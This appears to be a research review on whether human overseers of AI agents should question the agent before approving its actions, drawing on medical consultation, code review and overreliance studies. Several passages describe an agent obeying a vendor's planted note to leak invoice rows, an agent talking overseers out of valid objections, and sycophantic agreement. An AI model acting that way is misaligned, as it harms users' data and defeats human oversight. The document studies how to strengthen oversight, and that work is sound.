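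However, a transcript cannot include answers to questions that nobody asked. AMIE covered 64 per cent of the warning signs that the scenario writers considered important, more than either human group did. To learn about the rest, the reviewing doctor would have had to ask the patient. In later interviews, reviewing doctors said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient directly, which would have moved the review closer to a formal consultation.

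Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the lack of a chat may also have helped, because the fixed format gave AMIE fewer chances to invent details over several exchanges or to agree with the doctor to please them. But they think the format limited how well the doctor and the AI could work together. They did not test either suggestion against a version with a chat.

Other medical AI systems divide the work differently.

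| System | What the AI does | What the human overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE | Interviews the patient and drafts a note and message | Read the transcript, edit, approve or request a follow-up |
| K Health | Interviews the patient and suggests diagnoses and treatments | Review the transcript and deal with the patient directly |
| Mo | Chats with patients, except in high-risk cases | Rate each reply within 15 minutes, edit it or take over |
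| ASHABot | Answers questions from community health workers in India | Vote on an answer when the chatbot has none |

None of these systems, as Vedadi and colleagues describe them, relies on the overseer questioning the AI. K Health gives its clinicians the most direct access to the case, because they can ask the patient about anything the AI left out. Mo's doctors can step in before a conversation goes far wrong, but only if enough of them are available to follow every exchange.

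### Shared training, reputation and liability

The analogy with medicine is strongest when an agent makes an honest mistake. The caller in an antibiotic approval call may misread a laboratory result, and an agent may misread "summary totals". Both can answer follow-up questions sincerely and still be wrong. The analogy is weaker when an agent is following instructions planted by an attacker, because the caller is rarely controlled by someone who wants to harm the patient.

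Doctors also share training. A specialist knows which facts matter for an antibiotic and can notice when an account makes no medical sense. Many overseers don't understand an agent's commands as well as that, so they may ask worse questions than the hospitalists in Denver did. But an overseer can often check the facts much faster. A formal consultation requires a trip to the bedside and a full examination, while opening report.csv takes a few seconds.

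Reputation gives doctors a reason to be accurate, since someone who misleads a specialist will probably need that specialist's help again, but it does not always keep them honest. Green, Farber and colleagues (2000), in *Lying to each other*, surveyed junior doctors at four teaching hospitals, and 14 per cent of respondents said they would probably invent a laboratory value when speaking to a senior doctor. The survey used hypothetical situations, so it doesn't show how often this happens. An agent has no career to protect, and whether it has any similar reason to be truthful depends on how its developer trained it.

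The law also gives doctors a personal stake in the outcome. According to MDedge, a doctor's liability for curbside advice has traditionally depended on whether a doctor-patient relationship existed, but courts have let some lawsuits against consulting hospitalists go ahead. An agent cannot lose a licence or pay damages, so any legal responsibility has to fall on people and companies, possibly including an overseer who had no good way to check what the agent said.

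Written dialogue with an agent is easier to document than a conversation in a hospital corridor, because software can save every question and answer automatically. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *The Dangers of Curbside Consults… and Why We Need Them* notes that undocumented curbside advice sometimes plays a part in lawsuits. An investigator could later compare an agent's saved answers with the action log and see what the overseer knew when approving the action.

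## What do code review studies show?

Programmers approve each other's work in a process called code review, which resembles agent approval more closely than a medical consultation does. An author proposes a change to a program, usually as a pull request, which combines the changed lines with a short description. A reviewer reads the lines, asks questions or suggests improvements, and approves or refuses the change. The author can reply or upload a new version, and they continue until the reviewer is satisfied or someone abandons the change. Agents now write much of this code, so many reviewers already oversee agents.

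Code review studies help show what discussion adds when people can also look at the evidence themselves. A code reviewer has the whole change on the screen, whereas the hospitalists in Denver gave informal advice about patients they had not examined.

### Do reviewers need to meet?

Large companies used to review designs and code through formal inspections. Each reviewer read the document alone, and then the group met to go through it. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of lecture slides on inspection research, reports that each inspection of some 300 to 350 lines of code took about 20 person-hours.

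In 1993, Lawrence Votta measured the share of faults that reviewers first discovered at design inspection meetings at the telephone company AT&T. On average, they discovered only about 5 per cent at the meeting and the rest beforehand, according to McCarthy, Porter and colleagues in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*.

A later AT&T study of more than 100 code inspections seemed to contradict this. On average, reviewers discovered 33 per cent of the faults at the meeting, although they found nothing new at many meetings and as much as 80 per cent at others. McCarthy and colleagues asked developers how they worked and found that some searched for faults before the meeting, while others only got to know the code and left the search for the meeting. The second group would naturally find more faults there.

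Notes from 40 per cent of the code inspections showed that only 30 per cent of the faults first found at a meeting came up during or just after a visible discussion. If that share held for all the inspections, discussion led reviewers to about 10 per cent of all faults (30 per cent of the 33 per cent first found at meetings). Reviewers may have found many of the other meeting faults because the meeting made them look at the code again. The notes could have missed slower effects, such as a remark that helped someone spot a fault an hour later.

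### A second look or a discussion

McCarthy and colleagues then ran an experiment to separate the two explanations. They divided 21 graduate students into teams of three and gave them requirements documents for two control systems. One system monitored water levels, and its document had 42 known faults. The other was a car's cruise control, and its document had 26. None of the faults were planted. Every team had two sessions of up to two and a half hours for each document. In one method, the members searched alone in both sessions. In another, they searched alone in the first session and met in the second. In the third, they used the first session only to become familiar with the document and searched for faults together in the second.

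| Share of known faults found | Searched alone twice | Searched alone, then met | Prepared alone, then searched together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-level document | 47% (4 teams) | 29% (1 team) | 38% (1 team) |
| Cruise-control document | 42% (1 team) | 23% (2 teams) | 15% (4 teams) |
| Reported overall average | 46% | 23% | 19% |

The overall averages exaggerate the advantage of working alone, because four of the five inspections without a meeting used the water-level document, in which teams found a larger share of the faults regardless of method. Searching alone still did best on each document, but several of the per-document figures come from a single team.

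*A Family of Empirical Studies* reports a repeat of the experiment with 27 professional developers, in which inspections without meetings again found the most defects. Meetings did not seem to reveal a special kind of defect either. Only 5 of 42 defects turned up more often in inspections with meetings, and only one of those differences was statistically significant. *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) compared another pair of methods, with and without meetings, using 24 groups of three. The method with meetings took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more defects. *Assessing Software Review Meetings* (1997), a joint reanalysis of two independent experiments on this question, reports "many striking similarities" between their results.

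Industry records show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *Anywhere, Anytime Code Inspections* (Perpich, Perry and colleagues, 1997) compares almost 3,000 inspections, with and without meetings, at the telecommunications company Lucent. In new code, reviewers found 30 faults per thousand lines without a meeting and 29 with one. In repaired code, they found 3.1 without a meeting and 3.7 with one, or about a fifth more. This second difference is statistically significant, but Perpich and colleagues treat it as effectively zero because both numbers are so low. The company had not assigned inspections to the two methods at random, and the repairs that reviewers discussed in meetings were more than twice as long on average.

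These studies offer only limited evidence about questioning an agent. In the student experiment, the people who wrote the documents did not take part, so the reviewers could only discuss the faults with others who knew no more than they did. An agent, by contrast, has information about which files it used and what it did with them. The results do show that discussion should be compared with a second careful reading. An overseer who has five minutes to review report.csv may do better to reread the file than to discuss it.

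### Discussion removes false alarms

Meetings did have one clear advantage in that they helped reviewers discard mistaken objections. Johnson and Tjahjono found that groups that met reported significantly fewer false positives (supposed defects that were not real). In the experiments in *A Family of Empirical Studies*, inspections without meetings found the most defects but also produced the most false positives.

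A false positive in code review is roughly equivalent to an overseer refusing a safe action. If the analogy holds, questioning may do more to prevent these refusals than to help overseers notice unsafe actions. For example, an overseer who might otherwise refuse a request because it contains an unfamiliar address could ask about the address and learn that it belongs to the auditor's new office.

The same discussion can also lead a team to dismiss a real fault. McCarthy and colleagues measured this as meeting loss, the share of faults that an individual had found but the team left out of its report. Meeting loss averaged only about 5 per cent when members had searched alone before meeting.

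An example with otherwise invented numbers compares the two effects. Suppose an overseer reads 1,000 requests, of which 50 are unsafe, and at first objects to 40 of the unsafe ones and 100 of the safe ones. If questioning leads the overseer to withdraw half of the mistaken objections and 5 per cent of the correct ones, it prevents 50 wrongful refusals and causes two unsafe approvals. Questioning is then worthwhile unless an unsafe approval does more than 25 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal. But an agent would be defending its own work, unlike the reviewers in those meetings, and might talk the overseer out of more of the correct objections. If it did so for 20 per cent of them, questioning would cause eight unsafe approvals, and the break-even ratio would fall to about six.

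Participants in Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment preferred the review method that included meetings, although they did not find more defects with it. Overseers may similarly like being able to question an agent whether or not it helps them catch dangerous actions.

### Better ways of reading

The organization of an inspection mattered less than the reviewers and the code. *A Family of Empirical Studies* describes 88 inspections of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The researchers randomly varied the number of reviewers and teams. These choices explained about 2 per cent of the variation in the density of defects found, while the code and the particular reviewers explained about 50 per cent. According to the slides, reviewer expertise is the best explanation so far for how well inspections work.

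Specific instructions also helped. In other experiments, with 48 students and 21 professionals, some reviewers received a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of defect, such as missing functions. Others used a general checklist or read however they liked. Reviewers who followed a procedure found more of the defects it targeted than the other reviewers did, and just as many of the remaining defects. The checklists were no better than free reading.

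An approval screen could offer the same kind of help by giving the overseer a procedure, such as "Trace each column of the attachment to its source and compare it with the user's restrictions," rather than a checklist item such as "Is the attachment appropriate?" The overseer could follow the procedure by opening the file, asking the agent, or both.

### What reviewers ask

Most reviewers no longer hold formal meetings. They write comments next to lines of code, and the code's author replies when convenient. *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review* (Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues, 2018) examined 900 of these discussions that began with a reviewer's question, taken from three large open-source projects. The researchers sorted the questions into seven kinds, and the examples on the right apply them to the invoice task.

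| What the reviewer wants to know | Similar question for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Would another solution work? | "Could you send one total per supplier instead?" |
| Have I understood this correctly? | "Is each row a single invoice?" |
| Why did you do it this way? | "Why did you make a new file?" |
| How does this fit with the rest? | "Which other files does this one draw on?" |
| Is this part necessary? | "Does the auditor need the bank details?" |
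| Can someone with the right expertise help? | "Who decides what the auditor may see?" |
| Should this be a separate change? | "Can I approve the file before you send it?" |

Questions about alternative solutions were by far the most common, followed by questions that checked the reviewer's understanding and questions about the author's reasons. Questions about splitting a change were the least common.

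Many review questions are suggestions. Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh (2025), in *Interrogative Comments Posed by Review Comment Generators*, found that about 40 per cent of the review comments written by people on the Gerrit project were questions. In a sample of these questions, 63 per cent made a suggestion and only 2 per cent asked for the reason behind a change. Ebert (2018), in *Communicative Intention in Code Review Questions*, classified 499 questions from Android code reviews. Seeking information was the most common purpose, but fewer than half of the questions did so. Others suggested something, asked for an action or criticized the code.

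Overseers may therefore want a dialogue with an agent for reasons beyond finding out what it did. A reviewer who asks whether another solution would work has usually read the proposal and thought of an improvement. An overseer can make that kind of suggestion in a comment sent with a refusal, but such a comment isn't enough for a question that checks the overseer's understanding.

Some questions do expose defects, and others clear up false alarms. In one discussion that Pascarella and colleagues reproduce, a reviewer asked what would happen if a test could not find a security key it needed. The author explained that the program normally created a missing key, but agreed to add an error message in case that failed. In another, a reviewer suspected that part of a change did not belong there, and the author explained why it did.

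It is harder to say how often each happens, because these studies classify what reviewers wanted to know rather than count the defects their questions exposed. Pascarella and colleagues counted replies to the questions but did not assess how good the replies were. The AT&T notes come closer to a count of defects, with perhaps a tenth of faults emerging from discussion, but that figure includes every kind of discussion, not just questions to the author.

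### What happens when a reviewer is confused

Reviewers often do not understand what they are reading. *Confusion in Code Reviews*, by Ebert, Castor and colleagues, draws on 54 valid responses to three rounds of a survey and 307 review comments that expressed confusion. About 41 per cent of respondents said they felt confused at least half the time when reviewing other people's changes, compared with 12 per cent when their own changes were reviewed. Fewer than 1 per cent of the developers contacted in the first round replied, so these percentages may not represent reviewers in general.

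Reviewers were most often confused because the author had not explained the reason for the change. They were also confused by qualities such as speed or readability, and by existing code they did not know well.

Confused reviewers most often asked for information or studied the code until they understood it. A few tested the change. Others approved it without understanding it, which one reviewer described as "Blindly approve the change and hope your coworker knows what they're doing". Some became more likely to reject the change. Confusion can thus cause both unsafe approvals and wrongful rejections, and a good answer to a reviewer's question could prevent either.

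Pascarella and colleagues found that reviewers waited a median of seven hours for a code author's reply. A reviewer who is waiting has to either put the change aside and later remember what the question was about, or decide without the answer. The survey did not track unanswered questions separately, but the effect of confusion that developers reported most often was a delayed decision. An agent can usually reply in seconds, which removes one reason to approve without understanding. A fast reply does not help a reviewer who is too embarrassed, hurried or tired to ask.

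Review records probably miss some questions. Developers told Ebert and colleagues that they sometimes resolved confusion in meetings or in person. In a discussion organized by Pascarella and colleagues, reviewers at a software consultancy said they rarely wrote questions to check their understanding. One said they went to the colleague who had made the change instead.

### Can an author's explanation mislead?

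An author's explanation gives the reviewer something to compare with the code. If the author writes that a change deletes temporary files, but the code deletes the whole folder, the reviewer can see the mismatch. Without the description, the reviewer might assume that the author meant to delete everything. Similarly, if an agent describes report.csv as a table of totals, the overseer can check that description by opening the file.

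But an explanation can also remove a useful warning sign. In a survey by Ebert and colleagues, one reviewer reported being much more likely to reject a confusing change because good code is usually not confusing. If an agent gives a fluent reason for a badly designed change, the reviewer may stop feeling confused even though the code is no better. The survey did not test this effect by comparing reviewers with and without an explanation, but it would fit the Magentic-UI studies, in which people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

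Reviewers could note their concerns about the code before reading the explanation, but a similar precaution did not prevent overreliance in the loan application experiment.

### When AI writes most of the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of review at a company using AI, shows that human discussion did not keep up with the amount of code. The study followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. They reached the target after ten months, by which time the company had labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

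| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Together with the percentages in the table, these figures suggest that the number of pull requests that received a human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

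The typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month both before and after the change, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and approved the extra work without comment. Reviewers in the study by Yu and colleagues also wrote fewer comments per review as they handled more code from agents.

When people did review AI-written code, they did not simply approve it. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. After June 2025, those labelled as AI-written received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to completion, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. The study did not sort comments by purpose, so the extra ones may have been questions that authors could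 answer without changing the code, or authors may have dealt with more problems in each round. The AI-written changes may also have been harder to understand in ways that size does not capture.

The code author in this study was usually a developer working with an AI tool, which complicates the comparison with questioning an agent. The developer may not have written the code a reviewer asks about, and would then have to work out the answer or ask the AI. Questioning the agent directly would avoid that step, but the developer may know what the change was supposed to achieve, which the agent may have misunderstood.

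AI tools also write pull request titles in a more uniform format than developers do, according to He and colleagues. A reviewer can take a vague or careless description from a person as a sign that the author was in a hurry, but a tidy description from an agent is weaker evidence of how carefully the agent worked.

Quality did not obviously fall as human review declined. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This could mean that the missing comments would have caught few serious defects, or that the AI reviewers caught them instead. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects, failures once the code is in use, and code that is hard to maintain. The study therefore gives little reason to think that human questions are unnecessary,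 and it does not show how many defects they would have caught.

### Running the code

Code reviewers can also check an author's claims by running the program. If the author says that a change handles an empty file, the reviewer can run the program on one. Such checks are especially useful with agents, whose own estimates of whether their code works barely distinguish successes from failures. A test can miss defects in situations it does not cover, but its result does not depend on how well the author argues.

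Companies can also undo many software changes after approving them, so a missed defect may cause only a few hours of trouble if someone notices it and restores the earlier version. Quick approval is therefore more reasonable for these changes than for actions with immediate and permanent effects.

Many actions that agents propose cannot be tested first or undone. For example, an overseer cannot send report.csv to the auditor just to see whether it reveals too much, because the disclosure cannot be reversed. Other actions can be partly tested with a preview. Software can list the files that a command would delete, or show an email with its attachment open before it is sent. The overseer can then check the agent's answers against the preview, much as a reviewer does by running the code.

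## How much attention does questioning cost, and which actions justify it?

Overseers refuse a smaller share of dangerous requests as they handle more requests, so having to question the agent as well could tire them sooner and make their decisions worse. But questioning could also keep them alert, because it is hard to ask a sensible question about a request without reading it. Some evidence supports each prediction, though most of it comes from studies in which people reviewed an AI system's advice or plans without questioning an agent.

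### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes a person think, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it picked the wrong ingredient to remove a quarter of the time.

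In the ordinary versions, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, they had to decide before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
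| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I found this task difficult" (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing reduced overreliance on the AI by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people in the forcing versions still did much worse than people who had no AI.

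Forcing also made no difference to overall accuracy. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so the averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. This fall is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If 5 per cent of an agent's proposals were unsafe and forcing had the same effects, forcing would be worthwhile only if an unsafe approval did more than about five times as much damage as a wrongful refusal.

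People did not find the task harder with forcing, but they rated the system as more complex. They also liked and trusted it slightly less, although those differences could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so if a developer lets users pick their favourite approval screen, they may catch fewer mistakes.

Forcing helped people find the right ingredient whether they scored high or low on enjoyment of demanding mental work, but only high scorers became reliably better at choosing the best complete replacement.

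### Later tests of forced thinking

Other experiments have been less encouraging. In one described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports an earlier randomized trial, without AI, of an exercise meant to counter bias in doctors' diagnoses. The doctors believed the exercise worked, but it did not make their diagnoses more accurate, according to PSNet (2019), a US patient-safety website.

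Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to an approval decision in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to consider what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

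People who answered the assumption question accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was statistically significant only when compared with the what-if group, not with people who had no questions. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that the assumption group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the no-question group. The adjusted result contradicts the simpler comparison, and neither firmly supports adding questions.

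Answering both questions had no measurable extra benefit, although people rated the pair as more helpful than either question alone. Overall workload did not differ between the groups. In separate interviews, 12 people often went back to parts of the plan and source material they had skipped because of the questions. Questions can therefore get people to look again without making their final decisions more accurate.

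In all these studies, the person had to think or answer, and nobody questioned the AI. An agent's answers could save the overseer effort that forcing functions require. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests that forcing functions worked in Buçinca and colleagues' study because they made the task harder, which could give people more reason to use the explanation. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. That is another reason to prefer answers that point to a particular row or log entry.

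### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the harm goes beyond a day's tiredness. As agents do more of the work, they say, people get less practice, lose track of what is happening and become worse at stepping in. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare moments when they have to take over.

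Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired overseers approve plans that sound good, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of success. Training then favours agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

This position paper reports no new experiment. It relies on research on automation and other uses of AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and on developers' accounts of struggling to stay engaged. This evidence makes a decline in skill plausible, but the feedback loop is a hypothesis, and the evidence does not show how quickly people would lose skill by approving an agent's actions.

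They propose tracking whether overseers still ask for information when the stakes rise, because "a reviewer who stops asking questions has likely stopped reviewing". Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in code review, where reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review on average, while those whose rate stayed about the same did not write fewer. But better code would also draw fewer comments, so the drop does not prove inattention.

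If a company counted overseers' questions, they could ask more without reading the answers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may game such measures. They also suggest planting known errors among an agent's outputs, which would test directly whether the overseer notices problems.

### A time budget for 200 requests

Suppose an overseer receives 200 requests a day. Two minutes of questions on each would take 6 hours 40 minutes, while questioning only ten would take 20 minutes. Reading all 200 would take another 1 hour 50 minutes at the median pace of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with the ledger, about 33 seconds per decision. Reading and questioning every request would therefore take about eight and a half hours.

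The benefit of questioning only ten requests a day depends on which ten the overseer picks. Suppose two of the 200 daily requests are unsafe, and careful questioning exposes half of the unsafe requests it covers. Ten requests picked at random would include an unsafe one about every tenth day, so the overseer would catch one about every 20 days. If a good selection rule put one of the two unsafe requests among the ten each day, the overseer would catch one every two days. Questioning all 200 would catch one a day if the overseer stayed careful. But if fatigue cut the success rate to 10 per cent, the overseer would catch only one every five days, while spending 20 times as long as on ten requests.

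Questioning one agent can also hold up others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that need information from the same person, with separate penalties for interrupting the person, answering and waiting. They prove that no ranking that considers each agent separately is always best, because answering one question delays the rest. In 864 simulated cases, their method of coordinating the agents reduced the average total penalty by 18 to 31 per cent compared with three common rules for when to ask. The agents in this model ask the questions, but an overseer who questions one agent also keeps the others waiting. The model gives a reason to raise a question early, while the agent still has other work to do.

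### When is a question worth asking?

Questioning is worthwhile when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the overseer's time, wrongful refusals and delay. Let *p* be the chance that an action is unsafe and *H* the harm it would do. Let *d* be the increase that questioning brings in the chance of refusing an unsafe action, and *f* the same increase for a safe one. If *T* is the cost of the overseer's time, *R* the cost of a wrongful refusal and *W* the cost of delay, the overseer should ask when:

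*p* × *d* × *H* > *T* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R* + *W*

This is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) applies it to an agent deciding whether to interrupt its user for clarification.

Either *d* or *f* can be negative. If the agent tends to talk overseers into approving unsafe actions, *d* is negative, and questioning does more harm as the stakes rise. If questions mostly clear up false alarms, as discussion did in code inspections, *f* is negative, and questioning is justified more often.

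Suppose, using invented figures, that two minutes of an overseer's time costs $2, and wrongful refusals and delay add an average of $1. Questioning is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than $3 of expected harm.

| Action | Chance it is unsafe | Chance that questioning prevents the harm | Harm | Expected harm avoided | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a file | 1 in 100 | 50% | $20 | $0.10 | No |
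| Send report.csv | 1 in 100 | 50% | $5,000 | $25 | Yes |
| Send it, but the overseer asks only "Is this safe?" | 1 in 100 | 5% | $5,000 | $2.50 | No |
| Send it, but violations are rare | 1 in 2,000 | 50% | $5,000 | $1.25 | No |
| Delete the only copy of customer records | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $1,000,000 | $50 | Yes |

Rare harm can therefore justify questions if it is severe enough, but not if the questions are unlikely to expose it.

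Reversibility lowers *H* only if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose a bad edit costs $10 to undo and $2,000 if nobody notices. If people notice 95 per cent of bad edits, the average harm is about $110 per bad edit. If 1 in 100 edits is bad and questioning catches half of the bad ones, it prevents about $0.55 of harm per edit and isn't worth $3. If people notice only half of the bad edits, the average harm rises to $1,005, and questioning prevents about $5 of harm per edit.

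For a reversible action, the agent can sometimes report a doubt afterwards. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a "look-or-ask" standard. For every claim an action depends on, the agent must have seen that the claim is true, let the user settle it, or told the user about it while they can still undo the action. An agent that cancels a restaurant booking could meet the standard by saying straight away that a second booking also matched the request, provided the user can still restore the cancelled one. An email to an auditor can't be unsent, so the agent has to settle any doubt before sending it.

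Few overseers will work out probabilities for each request, so somebody has to turn the rule into a policy. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the policy should define high-impact actions by tool or type of operation, rather than leave the model to guess from the wording of a request. For example, a company could require questions before an agent deletes anything in bulk or sends an attachment to an outside address. The approval screen could also show whether the user can recover from a mistake, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends.

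### Optional, required and fixed questions

| Design | Extra time for 200 requests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Optional questions | 20 minutes if the overseer asks about ten | Nobody asks about a danger that looks routine |
| Required questions on every request | 6 hours 40 minutes | Asking becomes a formality |
| Required questions on ten high-impact requests | 20 minutes | The policy may miss a harmful action that looks ordinary |
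| Short fixed set, answered before the request appears | About 1 hour 7 minutes, at 20 seconds of reading each | Overseers stop reading, and unusual risks fall outside the set |

Optional questions take little attention, but people often don't make much use of conversational help. Requiring questions solves that problem only if people keep thinking about them. An overseer might start by asking what each row of a file contains, but by the fiftieth request they may paste the same question and approve as soon as a reply appears. The saved exchange would look like careful review even though the overseer hadn't read the answer.

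People can also ask for more control than they use. When Yan let participants set rules in advance, they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so the agent had to consult them each time. Participants in that group personally approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions the agent carried out. Too many interruptions may also lead people to turn off the safeguard. Zhong and colleagues describe users who switched on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

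A short, fixed set of questions saves the overseer from having to think of them. For report.csv, the software could require the agent to show where the file meets each of the user's restrictions and to answer "What have you not checked?" The agent could prepare its answers before the request appears, so nobody has to wait. But this is close to a fixed approval request with more evidence, and people can get used to it in the same way. Ghosh and colleagues found that a second question added nothing measurable, which is a reason to keep the set short.

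Overseers' limited time is a reason to require questions for only a few high-impact actions and leave them optional for the rest. The required questions should still vary with the action, so that an overseer cannot answer or approve from habit.

### Questioning plans or single commands

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, model how often an agent should stop for a check during a long task, assuming that a mistake spoils every later step. If each step goes right 90 per cent of the time, a ten-step task succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Checking every step wastes time, but checking only at the end means searching the whole history for the error and redoing everything after it. They use the model to find the stopping points that minimize the total expected time.

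They tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds when people checked at the chosen points, compared with 265 seconds when they checked only at the end. The intermediate checks shortened tasks by about 29 per cent when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5 per cent when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks. In an earlier study by the same researchers, one participant said "I'd rather do it myself" about an agent that needed checking at every step.

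The model includes only time, so it could skip a check just before the agent sends an email that can't be unsent. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. They also recommend reviewing the plan before work begins, because early errors often come from misunderstanding the goal.

Questioning plans fits the time budget. If the 200 daily commands belong to ten tasks, questioning each task's plan for two minutes takes 20 minutes. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. A plan also shows how the steps fit together. An overseer who sees "copy invoice rows into report.csv" followed by "email report.csv to the auditor" can spot a conflict with "summary totals only" that isn't visible in the final command alone.

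Some participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also wanted the agent to ask its clarifying questions all at once, and the start of a task is a natural time to do that.

But an agent can depart from its plan. In the invoice example, it reads the vendor's planted note only after starting work, so if asked about the plan beforehand, it could have truthfully said it would send only totals. The software therefore has to stop again when the agent changes its plan or reaches an irreversible step. Three of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants asked for a clearer view of what had changed since the previous plan. With that view, the overseer could ask why "copy invoice rows" had appeared before the agent sent the file to the auditor.

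## Should the questions go to the agent, to its records or to a second model?

An overseer who sees "copy invoice rows" appear in the plan can ask the agent why, check the action log, or have a second AI model examine the proposal. These sources draw on different information and can mislead in different ways.

| Source | What it draws on | What could distort the answer | How the overseer can check it |
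|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its plan, its reasoning and the files it read | Mistakes, a tendency to agree with the user, or training that rewards finishing the task | Compare the answer with the log or the file |
| Action log | The commands, files and recipients the software recorded | Gaps in the recording | Open the recorded files |
| Second model | Whatever the designer lets it read | Errors it shares with the agent, or objections to harmless actions | Look up the row or log entry behind each objection |

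The log contains no defense of the proposal, but no explanation of it either. In the invoice example, it shows that the agent read the vendor's note before copying the rows, but not that the note caused it to copy them. The overseer can refuse either way, because the rows break the user's "summary totals only" restriction. But the overseer needs to know the reason to decide what to do next. If the agent misread the restriction, a correction may be enough, but if it followed an attacker's instructions, the overseer should stop it and find out what else it has done.

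### Making the record quick to check

Most of a raw log is irrelevant to any one decision. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 records of agents browsing the web. The average run had about 12 steps, only three of which helped verify the agent's answer. The rest were failed attempts, abandoned searches and ordinary navigation.

The HANSEL system uses a language model to pick out the web pages behind an agent's answer. It reopens each page as the agent left it, with the same search terms and filters, and highlights the relevant parts. In one case, a user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in Highland Park. Someone checking the answer could see the wrong location in the search box, correct it and get the right results on the same page.

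Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary interface that linked to the agent's sources. Both interfaces offered the full record of the agent's steps. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had up to five minutes to accept or correct each one.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Participant submitted the right answer | 75.0% | 82.1% |
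| The same, when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| The same, when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average time, when the participant was right | 168 s | 130 s |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving is statistically reliable, but the difference in accuracy was four answers out of 56 and could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy. Zhang and colleagues warn that people may trust the selected evidence too much. Some participants used it to start their own checks, while others mostly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps without examining whether those steps were right.

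The selection can also be incomplete. HANSEL's model found 86 per cent of the pages that human annotators considered necessary. Participants checked finished answers with a researcher present, which probably made them more careful than someone approving the fiftieth request of the day.

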